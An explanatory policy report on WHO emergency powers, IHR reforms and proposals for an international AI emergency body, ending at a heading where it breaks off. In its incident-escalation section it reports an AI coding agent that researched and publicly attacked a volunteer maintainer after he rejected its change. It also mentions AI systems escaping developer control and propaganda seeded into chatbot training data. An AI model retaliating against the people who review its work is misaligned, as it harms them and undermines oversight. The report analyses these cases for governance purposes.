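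Trump's 2020 threat achieved very little that anyone can identify. In May the Assembly asked for an independent review of the response, but governments had been negotiating the resolution before Trump sent his letter. In June the WHO corrected its timeline, which had credited China with reporting the outbreak. American pressure may have contributed, though Trump's letter contained the same error. Tedros publicly rebuked China in January 2021 for delaying the entry of the WHO team studying the virus's origins, but by then Trump had lost the election and Joe Biden had promised to cancel the withdrawal.

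The threat was also badly designed. A threat changes behaviour only if the target knows what is demanded and expects to be spared if it complies. Trump never said what would count as "independence from China", and he announced the break before his own deadline. So the failure in 2020 doesn't prove that financial threats never work. A clearer demand, such as that the WHO publish the date of every unanswered request to China, might have had some effect.

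The 2026 exit has achieved more, but mostly savings. The United States saves several hundred million dollars a year, although it could have stopped its voluntary contributions without leaving. The WHO has merged departments and halved its top management, as some of its critics had wanted. Even the candidates for Director-General now talk like reformers. In his manifesto, Kluge calls the organization "overstretched, under-focused, and overly bureaucratic" (quoted in Sassmannshausen, 2026, *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six Contenders Emerge*), and Balkhy promises a WHO "measured by value".

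None of this makes the WHO more independent of China. Having less money doesn't give its staff any new way to get data from a government. It may even make them more dependent on what governments choose to report, if the cuts have reduced the number of people who look for outbreaks and check official accounts.

The exit has also not led China to release the missing data or the WHO to admit any specific mistake. During the notice period, the WHO publicly said that China had withheld data, but the exit probably had little to do with that. Tedros had been asking for the data for years, and his expert panel began its work long before Trump returned to office.

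The losses are easier to see. The United States has no say in the Board's shortlist and will probably have none in the final choice, in an election where China is sponsoring a candidate. It may also lose information, because the WHO's confidential outbreak reports go to governments bound by the IHR, and whether the United States is still bound by that treaty is now about as unclear as whether it is still a WHO member.

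Ten months is a short time to judge, and the exit could still succeed in two ways. It could deter the next Director-General, who will know that vouching for a secretive government can lose the WHO its largest donor. Washington can also offer to come back, and a WHO that has lost so much money might agree to good terms in return. For now, though, the critics' case is stronger. The United States can no longer threaten to leave, and there is no public list of reforms that would bring it back.

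### The same pressure from the other side

Punishing the WHO to deter deference may make a Director-General more honest about secretive states, or it may only make them more careful not to offend the largest funder. Softening a finding to keep American money would be deference, just as softening one to keep Chinese data would be. Tedros would have deserved little credit if he had criticized China in May 2020 only because Trump was threatening the WHO's budget.

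There is a small hint of this problem in how the WHO handled the search for the virus's origins. Its June 2025 press release named only China for withholding data, although Germany and the United States had not sent everything either. This was probably because the Chinese data mattered far more. But the WHO was also trying to persuade the United States, its largest donor, to stay, so it had a reason not to embarrass Washington, much as it had with Beijing in January 2020.

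China's leverage over the WHO came from its ability to withhold evidence about one outbreak, which it had only because the outbreak began there. The United States had broader leverage because it could withhold money at any time and over any subject, including an outbreak on its own territory. If a dangerous new disease had appeared in Texas in 2019, the Director-General would have depended on the US government for both the data and a large part of the WHO's income.

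The WHO no longer depends on US money, but losing it has done the organization great harm. Its largest funders are now a private foundation and two institutions that cannot vote, and its member states are trying to raise the share of the budget that comes from dues. No single government can now do as much damage by stopping its voluntary contributions. But China's influence in 2020 came mainly from its control of the evidence, which a change in the WHO's funders does not affect.

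## Would the rules adopted since 2020 have changed what happened?

New rules might help the WHO get evidence a government is withholding, which new funders cannot do. Since 2020, member states have amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) and adopted a separate pandemic treaty, which is not yet in force. Neither lets the WHO enter a country uninvited, and the limits on sharing what governments tell the WHO in confidence have barely changed.

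### What the Independent Panel asked for

In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response made four proposals that would have left the WHO less dependent on states:

- The WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks at once, without a government's prior approval.
- It should be able to investigate in any country at short notice, with access to sites and samples and standing visas for its experts.
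- The Director-General should serve a single seven-year term, with no re-election.
- Member states should stop earmarking their money and raise their dues to two thirds of the WHO's base budget.

Zhong Nanshan, the doctor who had confirmed human-to-human transmission on Chinese television, was one of the 13 members who signed the Panel's report. So at least one prominent Chinese scientist supported the call for short-notice access, though his government did not.

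The funding proposal made the most progress. In 2022 the World Health Assembly agreed to aim for dues that cover half the base budget by about 2030, and it raised them by 20% in 2023 and by another 20% in 2025, or 44% in all. The main resistance came from Washington. Reuters reported in January 2022 that the Biden administration opposed the increase, partly because it doubted the WHO's ability to confront future threats, including from China. The administration preferred a separate fund controlled by donors, which would have left the WHO as dependent on them as before.

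Governments dropped the proposal to limit the Director-General to a single term. A Director-General still serves five years and can run once more, so whoever wins in May 2027 will have the same reason to avoid offending the governments that vote as Tedros had in January 2020.

They also dropped the powers to publish and investigate, although the United States had proposed similar powers in January 2022. The American draft would have added genetic sequences to the information that a state must send the WHO. It would have given governments 48 hours to accept or refuse the WHO's help, and required them to give reasons for keeping investigators out. It also included a committee to monitor compliance. In May 2022, African governments objected to fast-tracking the American proposals. They wanted to negotiate all the changes together, including better access to vaccines and medicines.

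A working group then considered more than 300 proposals over eight sessions, according to Think Global Health, and delegates were still arguing in the last week. Much of the negotiation took place in private, so it is hard to say which governments cut which clauses. China had an obvious reason to oppose inspections, but so did any state with laboratories it did not want foreigners to visit.

### The amended Health Regulations

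The World Health Assembly adopted the resulting amendments on 1 June 2024 in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). They took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not rejected them.

The most visible change is a new top level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General must first find that an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It becomes a pandemic emergency if a communicable disease is causing it and it meets all four of these tests:

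1. It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" let a Director-General act before hospitals fill up. In January 2020, the Emergency Committee had asked for an intermediate warning that the WHO could give before a PHEIC, but governments added one above it instead. The new alarm gives the WHO no new powers over states, because WHO recommendations remain "non-binding advice".

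The duties to notify and verify have hardly changed, and both 24-hour deadlines remain. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* (Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and colleagues, 2025) says the amendments make the notification timeline more specific, but the adopted text of Article 6 keeps the 2005 deadline.

Two changes of wording matter a little more. The old Article 8 said that a state with too little information to complete its assessment "may" keep the WHO advised, and the old Article 10 said that the WHO "may" tell other states what it knows when a government refuses help and the risk is great enough. Both articles now use "should". In a treaty "should" is weaker than "shall", so neither change creates a firm obligation, but a Director-General who keeps quiet after a refusal now has to explain why.

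The new implementation committee is very different from the compliance committee in the American draft. Every state party to the IHR belongs to it, and it needs to meet only once every two years. According to the World Health Assembly text, it is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a "non-punitive" way. It deals mainly with cooperation and money for poorer countries. It can discuss why a government was slow to answer the WHO, but it cannot penalize anyone.

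Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Independent Panel, still welcomed the amendments. She told Health Policy Watch that they could help stop outbreaks early "if fully implemented", and was pleased that the rules now defined a pandemic emergency. They may help in countries that want to report but lack laboratories or trained staff, but money and advice won't help much when a government has good laboratories and orders them not to publish.

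### The American rejection

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty and could let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. They also objected to provisions on digital health documents and complained that the amendments did too little about China's political influence over the WHO.

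The first objection is wrong because governments remain free to ignore the WHO's recommendations. Kamin-Friedman and colleagues made the same point to Israelis who feared for their country's sovereignty. The text on digital documents lets states issue health documents in digital or non-digital form, but it requires that people be able to check a document's authenticity and that the WHO develop technical guidance, including standards.

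The complaint about China is much stronger, because nothing in the amendments would stop a government from withholding data as China did. But it is an odd reason for rejecting them, because the old rules are even weaker and still apply to the United States, if the IHR bind it at all. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the one about sovereignty, since only a WHO with more power over its members could have made China open its laboratories, and that power would have applied to American laboratories too.

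### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only states that ratify it, and no state can sign it yet.

The Agreement includes an unusually explicit sovereignty clause, under which the treaty gives the WHO secretariat no authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies, or to require measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. This addresses the fear that the WHO could take over national health policy. It also confirms that the secretariat could not use the treaty to order a government to let investigators in.

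The annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing remains unfinished. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return they would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Developing countries want this because many waited months for COVID-19 vaccines while rich countries bought up the supply.

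The Assembly had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two models that negotiators were considering in July, the Africa Group's "federated" system and the European Union's "hybrid" one. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, recognized sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data would be held, who could use them and on what terms, and when a company would start to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether to write the full contracts into the annex or to set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

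Accounts of the talks since then vary in tone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that the September session produced no consensus but that delegates saw their positions converging. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Eight days later, Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) described the talks as stalled, with developing countries on one side and the United States and some rich European countries on the other. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated after another session in November that they meant to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, though they had missed the previous deadline.

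The UN General Assembly passed a broader, non-binding declaration about pandemics on 12 October 2026 by 153 votes to 3. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. Governments had planned to approve it by consensus in September, but the United States and a few others objected. Global Issues reported that the American delegate had complained of "divisive ideologies" and of the references to the unfinished annex. The vote shows wide support for cooperation in general, but many of the 153 governments still disagree about the annex.

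### January 2020 under the new rules

Suppose that the amended IHR had been in force when the WHO found the Wuhan bulletin, and that everyone otherwise behaved as they did.

| Step | What would differ | What would still rest on China's consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January: the request for verification | If China refused help and the risk was great enough, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knew | How much China put in its answer |
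| 2–12 January: the withheld genome | Nothing, unless the annex were also in force | The release of the sequences by state laboratories |
| 20 January: the visit to Wuhan | Nothing | Entry, the places visited and the data shown |
| 22 January: the Emergency Committee | Tedros could later have declared a pandemic emergency | Most of the evidence, though not the decision |

Under the amended rules, China would have had the same 24 hours to answer the WHO's request and could have sent the same short briefing on 3 January. The stronger wording on sharing information with other governments applies only when a state "does not accept" the WHO's offer of help. China did not openly refuse the offer of 2 January. It sent some information and put off the rest, and the amended Article 10 sets no deadline after which delay counts as refusal. The American proposal of 2022 would have required an answer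 to the offer by about 4 January. If China had not accepted by then, the WHO could have told other governments so, though it could have told them little about the patients that was not already public.

Article 6 still does not name genetic sequences. It calls for "laboratory results" where possible, which arguably includes a genome. The rule could have been read that way in 2020 too, but the National Health Commission still ordered laboratories not to publish.

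A finished annex might help here, depending on what it requires. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what a state must do when it detects a pathogen. The draft that Ramakrishnan quotes covers pathogens with "the potential for sustained transmission in humans". In the first week of January 2020 Chinese investigators were reporting no significant human-to-human transmission, so China could have claimed that the virus did not qualify. The virus's similarity to SARS would have been good evidence against that claim, but the WHO learned of the similarity from the sequences China was then withholding.

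The annex's exchange of samples for vaccines would probably have had little appeal for China anyway. A country without vaccine factories has a strong reason to make that trade, but China could produce its own vaccines, and its officials were worried about losing control of the news. A clear legal duty might still have helped scientists such as Zhang Yongzhen, who could have told their superiors that China was obliged to publish. This is speculative, and Zhang's team published without such a duty.

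**The visit.** Under Article 13, the WHO still sends experts when a state requests them or accepts an offer, so its team would still have waited for permission and reached Wuhan 18 days after the offer of help. The Independent Panel's proposals would have changed the law most at this step. With the right to short-notice access that the Panel proposed, the WHO could have demanded entry in the first week of January. China could still have refused to admit the experts, but it would have been openly breaking a treaty, and other governments would have had good reason to suspect that the outbreak was worse than reported.

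The committee's members could have split evenly again, because the definition of a PHEIC has not changed. Chinese officials would still have presented their case, and the committee should still include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. China still could not have asked for a postponement or vetoed a declaration. Tedros now has to send all states the evidence behind any temporary recommendations and the names of the committee's members, which makes a weak decision easier to criticize afterwards.

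The new alarm could have made a difference later. On 22 January the case for a pandemic emergency would have been weak, because only a handful of infections were known abroad. By late February, with large outbreaks in South Korea, Iran and Italy, the "high risk" tests look much easier to meet. Tedros could then have used a formally defined term, perhaps two weeks before he called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. He would not have needed China's agreement. Some governments that had treated the PHEIC as a routine notice might have acted sooner, but many had ignored what was then the WHO's highest alarm in January and could have ignored a higher one too.

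### Mpox in 2024

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a continental emergency without waiting for the WHO. It gained that power in 2022, after African countries had struggled to get COVID-19 vaccines. It first used the power on 13 August 2024, over mpox, and Tedros declared a PHEIC the next day.

Africa CDC may have added pressure on the WHO to act, but Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would call his Emergency Committee, so a decision was already coming. The two agencies then drew up a joint response plan. The larger problem was that neither had enough money to deliver vaccines, tests and staff quickly on its own.

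A separate emergency declaration by a regional agency could have been useful in January 2020, while the WHO's committee was split. But an Asian version of Africa CDC would also have depended on China for data. Africa CDC's rules require it to consult closely with the affected states, and they do not define a continental emergency or specify who declares one. A declaration in the regions the virus was about to reach looks more promising. Since 2022 the European Union has been able to declare a health emergency on behalf of its members without consulting Beijing. In January 2020, it would still have had to judge the danger from incomplete Chinese figures.

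### Ebola in 2026

The amended IHR had their first serious test in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and spread to Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Uganda confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May, in people who had travelled from Congo. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the two countries then had ten confirmed cases between them, and Congo had another 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

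The declaration came two days after the first confirmed case abroad, compared with 17 days after the Thai case in 2020. Tedros made it before the Emergency Committee met, which he told reporters no Director-General had done before, according to the briefing published by WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him, including that this was not a pandemic emergency.

The WHO also moved faster than Africa CDC this time. When Tedros acted, the African agency was still consulting its experts about a continental declaration, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by IPPS, a secretariat that works to speed up the development of vaccines, tests and treatments.

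The amendments contributed little to this speed. Tedros relied on the second paragraph of Article 12, which dates from 2005. Under that rule, a Director-General who agrees with the affected states that there is an emergency needs the committee's advice only on what to recommend. Only his finding on the pandemic emergency was new, and it did not make the alarm any faster. He had changed how he used his powers, perhaps because of the criticism after 2020, and he no longer had an election to win.

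The fast alarm did not stop the epidemic, either. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it. Uganda got it under control, and the committee noted in August that the country had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It kept spreading in Congo, where armed conflict was driving people from their homes. By 2 December Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers there were following up only about four fifths of patients' contacts, against a target of 95%. The same declaration covered both countries, so the difference must come mainly from local conditions.

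The WHO's position on travel has not softened. In its statement of 17 May, it told other countries not to close their borders, saying that such measures "have no basis in science". It had a practical argument, that closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings, but the sweeping claim about science is hard to reconcile with its own advice that patients and their contacts should not travel abroad.

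Congo and Uganda also made the decision easier than China had. Tedros consulted both health ministers first, and WHO thanked the two governments in its statement for their "frankness in assessing the risk". The shortcut in Article 12 works only when the affected states agree that there is an emergency. If Tedros had tried to use it on 20 January 2020 and Beijing had objected, the question would have gone to the committee on the 22nd, when its members were evenly split.

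## What international AI emergency bodies have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no international body has even the WHO's limited powers when it comes to AI, and none can declare an AI emergency. The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss how to govern it, but neither has emergency powers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, concluded that no international institution yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

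In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems. That year, a UN advisory body also said that international AI governance should include emergency response. Most recent proposals are more modest, and several would not create a new organization.

### What companies must report now

AI companies already have to report some incidents to individual regulators, but not to an international body. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office.

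*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules and found that most apply only after someone or something has been harmed. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the company may never find out whether the theft had either result.

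The deadlines are also long by the WHO's standards. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that discovered a critical incident without such an imminent risk on 31 December could report it to California as late as 15 January, by which date in 2020 the new coronavirus had reached Thailand.

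Neither law has a way to count small incidents together when they add up to a large one. Outsiders mostly rely on public databases compiled from news reports. The database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Some of that increase must reflect growing press interest in AI, so the increase is a poor measure of how much more dangerous AI has become.

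### A test for escalation

Gomez and her co-authors, most of them from a research taskforce run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, wanted a common test that any government or company could use to decide whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight questions:

1. **Was AI a cause?** If not, the assessor discards the incident.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military systems, for example.
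3. **Has the incident met an immediate trigger?** There are three triggers: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; or the developer has no confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down. Any one of these means escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
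4. **Is it part of a pattern?** The assessor treats incidents with the same root cause as one large incident if they happened close enough together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar way of using AI, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **How bad is the harm?** Harm at level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale means escalation.
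6. **Does stopping the spread require other countries?** Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if containing it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible.
7. **Will permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, the incident escalates even if it has stopped spreading.
8. **Was it a near miss?** If the harm would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could plausibly happen elsewhere, other countries get an alert.

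The test therefore has three possible results: escalate, alert or discard. An alert is roughly the intermediate warning that the WHO's Emergency Committee asked for in January 2020.

Several of the questions come from the IHR. The immediate triggers copy the treaty's list of diseases that states must always report. The first question, like the IHR, does not require a confirmed cause, because a government often has to raise the alarm before anyone knows what happened. The sixth, like the IHR's decision instrument, makes the risk of international spread a reason to act even when the harm so far is small.

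The rest draws on other industries. EU rules already require banks to combine related computer failures when judging how serious they are, and set numerical thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients. The near-miss question has precedents in aviation and chemical safety, where investigators learn a lot from accidents that almost happened.

### One incident, question by question

In February 2026 an AI coding agent using the name "MJ Rathbun" proposed a change to matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the volunteer and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Nobody publicly identified the agent's operator or its underlying model.

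Gomez and colleagues assessed the incident as follows:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Yes, with high confidence | The agent acted autonomously |
| 2. Scope | In scope | No exclusion applied |
| 3. Immediate trigger | No | The agent stayed within its normal computing environment, and its developer could still step in |
| 4. Pattern | No | They knew of no earlier related case |
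| 5. Severity | Level 2–3 | It damaged one person's reputation |
| 6. Spread | No | The harm was not spreading across borders |
| 7. Permanent damage | Not across borders | Some of the harm was irreversible, but it stayed local |
| 8. Near miss | Yes | Retaliation against human oversight could cause severe harm if many agents did it |

The result was an alert. A sudden rise in agents attacking software maintainers would have changed the answer to the fourth question and probably led to escalation.

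An alert seems about right for a nasty blog post, but the answer to the third question, whether the developer has a *confirmed* ability to intervene, is doubtful. If nobody knew which model the agent was using or who was running it, it is hard to see who could have confirmed this. Under a literal reading of the test, the incident would have gone straight to escalation. Either the wording is too broad or the assessors made a reassuring assumption where they lacked evidence. The second would be uncomfortably close to what the WHO did in its notice of 12 January 2020.

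Some of the other results are shaky too. The second question excludes no domain, but the assessors discarded reports about Israel's military targeting systems because they were military. They acknowledged that this removed the most severe incident in their sample. They also give two explanations for why a wave of sexualized fake images made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led to escalation. They first attribute it to the total severity of the harm, but elsewhere they say that the severity question did not work and that the spread across borders decided it. These problems are reasonable in a first draft, but they suggest that two assessors could easily reach different answers under pressure, as the two halves of the Emergency Committee did.

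The sixth question could also produce too many alarms. A popular chatbot will eventually cause some harm in two countries, and the test sets no minimum severity. Gomez and colleagues noticed a version of this problem with psychological harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harm of that kind never stops, so the incident would stay escalated permanently. They suggest following financial regulators, who agree on a normal level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses rise well above it. Gomez and Machado's shorter summary of the research, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, lists agreeing on such baselines among the next steps.

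### What happens when evidence is missing

The framework's treatment of uncertainty is its most useful part for an emergency like the one in Wuhan. Gomez and colleagues measure permanent damage with a number, *D*, from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). They estimate it separately for four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the system, and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is also set to 1 for the two repair stages.

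Nobody will know *D* on the first day, so the assessor uses the highest value that the first reports allow. If those reports are consistent with anything from 10% to 80% of the damage being permanent, the assessor acts as if *D* were 0.8 and lowers it only when better evidence arrives. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. The assessor can call off a response that proves unnecessary, but may lose the chance to act by dismissing a serious incident.

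In January 2020, missing data gave half the Emergency Committee a reason to wait. Under a rule that assumed the worst when data were missing, a government that withheld data would make the incident look more serious. That would remove much of the benefit of secrecy, at least when other countries already know that something has gone wrong.

However, the first question can have the opposite effect. In November 2025 Indian police broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody outside the investigation knew whether the suspects had used AI, and the police and OpenAI held the records that might have shown whether they had. The assessors discarded the case, although their own rules seem to require them to keep an incident open when they have little confidence about AI's role. They do ask whether the test needs a "hold for investigation" category. Without one, whoever controls the evidence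 that AI was involved can keep an incident out of the process.

Companies will often be in that position, since they can see what their models do and have little reason to report it. But their records would not show everything. A Russian network of more than 280 websites published propaganda designed to end up in AI training data, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors uncovered the wider campaign, most of which left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. An AI emergency body would need to be free to use outside sources like these, much as the WHO can use news reports without asking the government concerned.

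The paper doesn't specify who should run the test or what would follow an escalation, and it leaves the design of institutions to later work. It is meant as a shared reference for governments, which would keep their own laws and powers.

### Treaties kept in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments will not agree on a strong international body now, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They expect a serious crisis to change this briefly, and want governments to have plans ready when it does.

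The plans would include draft treaties made of separate parts, so that negotiators could pick the ones that fit the crisis. One precedent is the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a draft years before other governments were ready to accept it. Governments would also agree in advance on "red lines", such as AI help with designing biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger a response. Each government would give itself emergency powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems. These powers would take effect under conditions set in advance, and courts could review their use. Companies would build in ways to shut their systems down, and rival governments would set up hotlines like the one between Washington and Moscow.

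The evidence for this strategy comes from three crises. After the financial crash of 2007–2008, governments acted quickly, largely through existing institutions such as central banks. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. COVID-19 is the cautionary case, because national interests and arguments about blame kept governments from cooperating.

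Three selected cases can't establish a general rule, and COVID-19 fits the paper's rule badly. The paper attributes the failure partly to a lack of institutional foundations, but in January 2020 the WHO had a binding treaty, an emergency procedure, offices around the world and the experience of SARS. Even with that preparation, which is far more than anyone has made for AI, the WHO couldn't get the patient data it wanted from China.

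The draft treaties would also leave the hardest questions open. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that negotiators agree on the main obligations now and put off enforcement, cost and limits on sovereignty until a treaty is ready to take effect. That makes a draft easier to write, but governments weakened the pandemic rules on those same issues.

### A network of national institutes

The same paper proposes rapid-response teams drawn from the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The teams would diagnose the problem, help stop it from getting worse and advise governments. The WHO sends similar teams to outbreaks, and many countries have them for cyberattacks.

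This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, because the institutes already have technical staff, joint research and agreements with leading AI companies. They would need more money and a formal role in emergencies, which few have now. The authors suggest starting among countries that already trust each other, such as members of the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A team of American allies would be well placed to help with an emergency in London or Tokyo, but China, which was not a founding member of the network, would have little reason to let it in.

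### An AI version of the nuclear agency

In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. He and two other OpenAI leaders had proposed one in 2023. Their version would cover projects above a certain level of computing power or capability, and could inspect systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits.

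This proposal goes furthest beyond the WHO's powers. Altman's support is notable because OpenAI would itself be subject to inspection, though a company gives up very little by asking for an agency that does not exist. The comparison with the IAEA is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, decide for themselves which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors.

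### A system centred on the United Nations

The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, wants to build the system around the United Nations. People from Chinese institutions wrote most of its 2025 report, though one co-lead was from the University of Cambridge. The report, which circulated more widely in November 2026, proposes an international network to monitor AI. Companies and governments in the network would disclose new capabilities and safety incidents. Countries would test advanced models together, publish the results and share their testing tools.

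The report cites the WHO as a useful reference for early warning and rapid joint action, and mentions the IHR's Emergency Committees in a footnote. It warns against simply copying older institutions, because AI changes faster and is harder to define. Its view of the WHO is generous, since it lists "trans-regional source tracking" among the ways the WHO prevents outbreaks, even though the WHO is still waiting for the Chinese data it needs to trace the source of COVID-19.

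Disclosure would depend on whether those who hold the information are willing to share it. That is a serious weakness in an emergency, when they have the most reason to keep quiet.

### The case against a new body

One could also argue that existing treaties are enough. An AI emergency would usually take a familiar form, such as an epidemic, a cyberattack, a nuclear accident or a financial crash, and governments already have rules for many of these. If someone used AI to design a virus, Article 7 of the IHR would require the affected state to share what it knew, whatever the virus's origin. A 1986 treaty requires states to warn promptly of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

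This argument is strong for emergencies that have already caused damage. Relying on existing agencies would also spare governments a negotiation that, judging by the pandemic agreement, could take years. But those agencies would see the epidemic or the crash and might miss the AI system behind it, especially if the system was in another country. They would also be of little help with a stolen model or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone. Those are two of the three cases in which Gomez and colleagues want the alarm raised immediately.

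### How the proposals compare

Many of the designs are incomplete, so some answers in the table are inferences, particularly in the last column.

| Proposal | Who reports | Who verifies | Who declares | What follows | Who pays | Can the implicated state block a step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation test (Gomez and colleagues) | Mainly AI developers; also incident databases | Not settled | Not settled | An international response or an alert | Not settled | It has no veto, but it could withhold evidence |
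| Prepared protocols (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Companies, to governments | National institutes and joint investigations | Each government, under conditions set in advance | Emergency powers, shutdowns and draft treaties | Mainly governments | Yes, by not using its powers or not signing |
| Rapid-response teams (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Companies and national institutes | The teams | Nobody | Technical help and advice | Participating governments | Yes, by refusing entry |
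| AI version of the IAEA (OpenAI's 2023 outline) | Developers of the most powerful systems | International inspectors | Not settled | Audits and limits on use | Not settled | Yes, by staying out or refusing inspectors |
| UN monitoring network (World Internet Conference) | Companies and governments | Joint international tests | Not part of the monitoring plan | Shared warnings | Not part of the monitoring plan | Yes, by not disclosing |
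| Existing treaties | Mostly governments | Existing agencies | The WHO for disease; it varies elsewhere | Whatever each treaty provides | Existing budgets | It cannot veto a WHO declaration, but it can usually refuse entry |

### Which of the WHO's weaknesses would they fix?

The escalation test does the most to fix the flaws in the WHO's alarm. It adds a middle level, and its worst-case rule makes it harder to treat missing evidence as good news. But no person or institution has the authority to use the test yet, whereas the WHO did have the authority to declare an emergency, which was its one strong power.

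Reports from companies would give an AI body a source of information that the WHO lacked in Wuhan, where state laboratories and hospitals held most of the evidence. But a company might not be able to send those reports if its own government told it not to.

The WHO cannot enter a country uninvited. Only an agency like the IAEA would address this, and only in countries that had agreed to inspections beforehand. The prepared protocols could include a right of entry, but that would leave the argument over sovereignty until later.

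Confidentiality could be a bigger problem for an AI emergency body than for the WHO. The WHO has to protect what governments tell it during an outbreak, and an AI body would also have to protect company secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues ask companies to commit to sharing information that has no "national security or competition implications". In an emergency, that exception could cover nearly all the information the body needs.

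None of the proposals gives much detail on funding or leadership, including whether an AI body would rely on compulsory dues or voluntary contributions and whether its head could stand for re-election. In January 2020 the WHO relied mostly on voluntary contributions, and Tedros could stand again. An AI agency could easily start with the same arrangement, since governments know it well and it gives them the most control.

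## How would an AI emergency body fare if the emergency began in the United States or China?

An AI emergency body with the WHO's powers would probably notice an emergency early, because the victims would have their own computer records. Proving where the damage came from would be much harder if only an American or Chinese company and its government could examine the suspected model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, already faces a similar problem, though it has far stronger legal powers than the WHO has ever had. It has been questioning two American developers since the summer of 2026.

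### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

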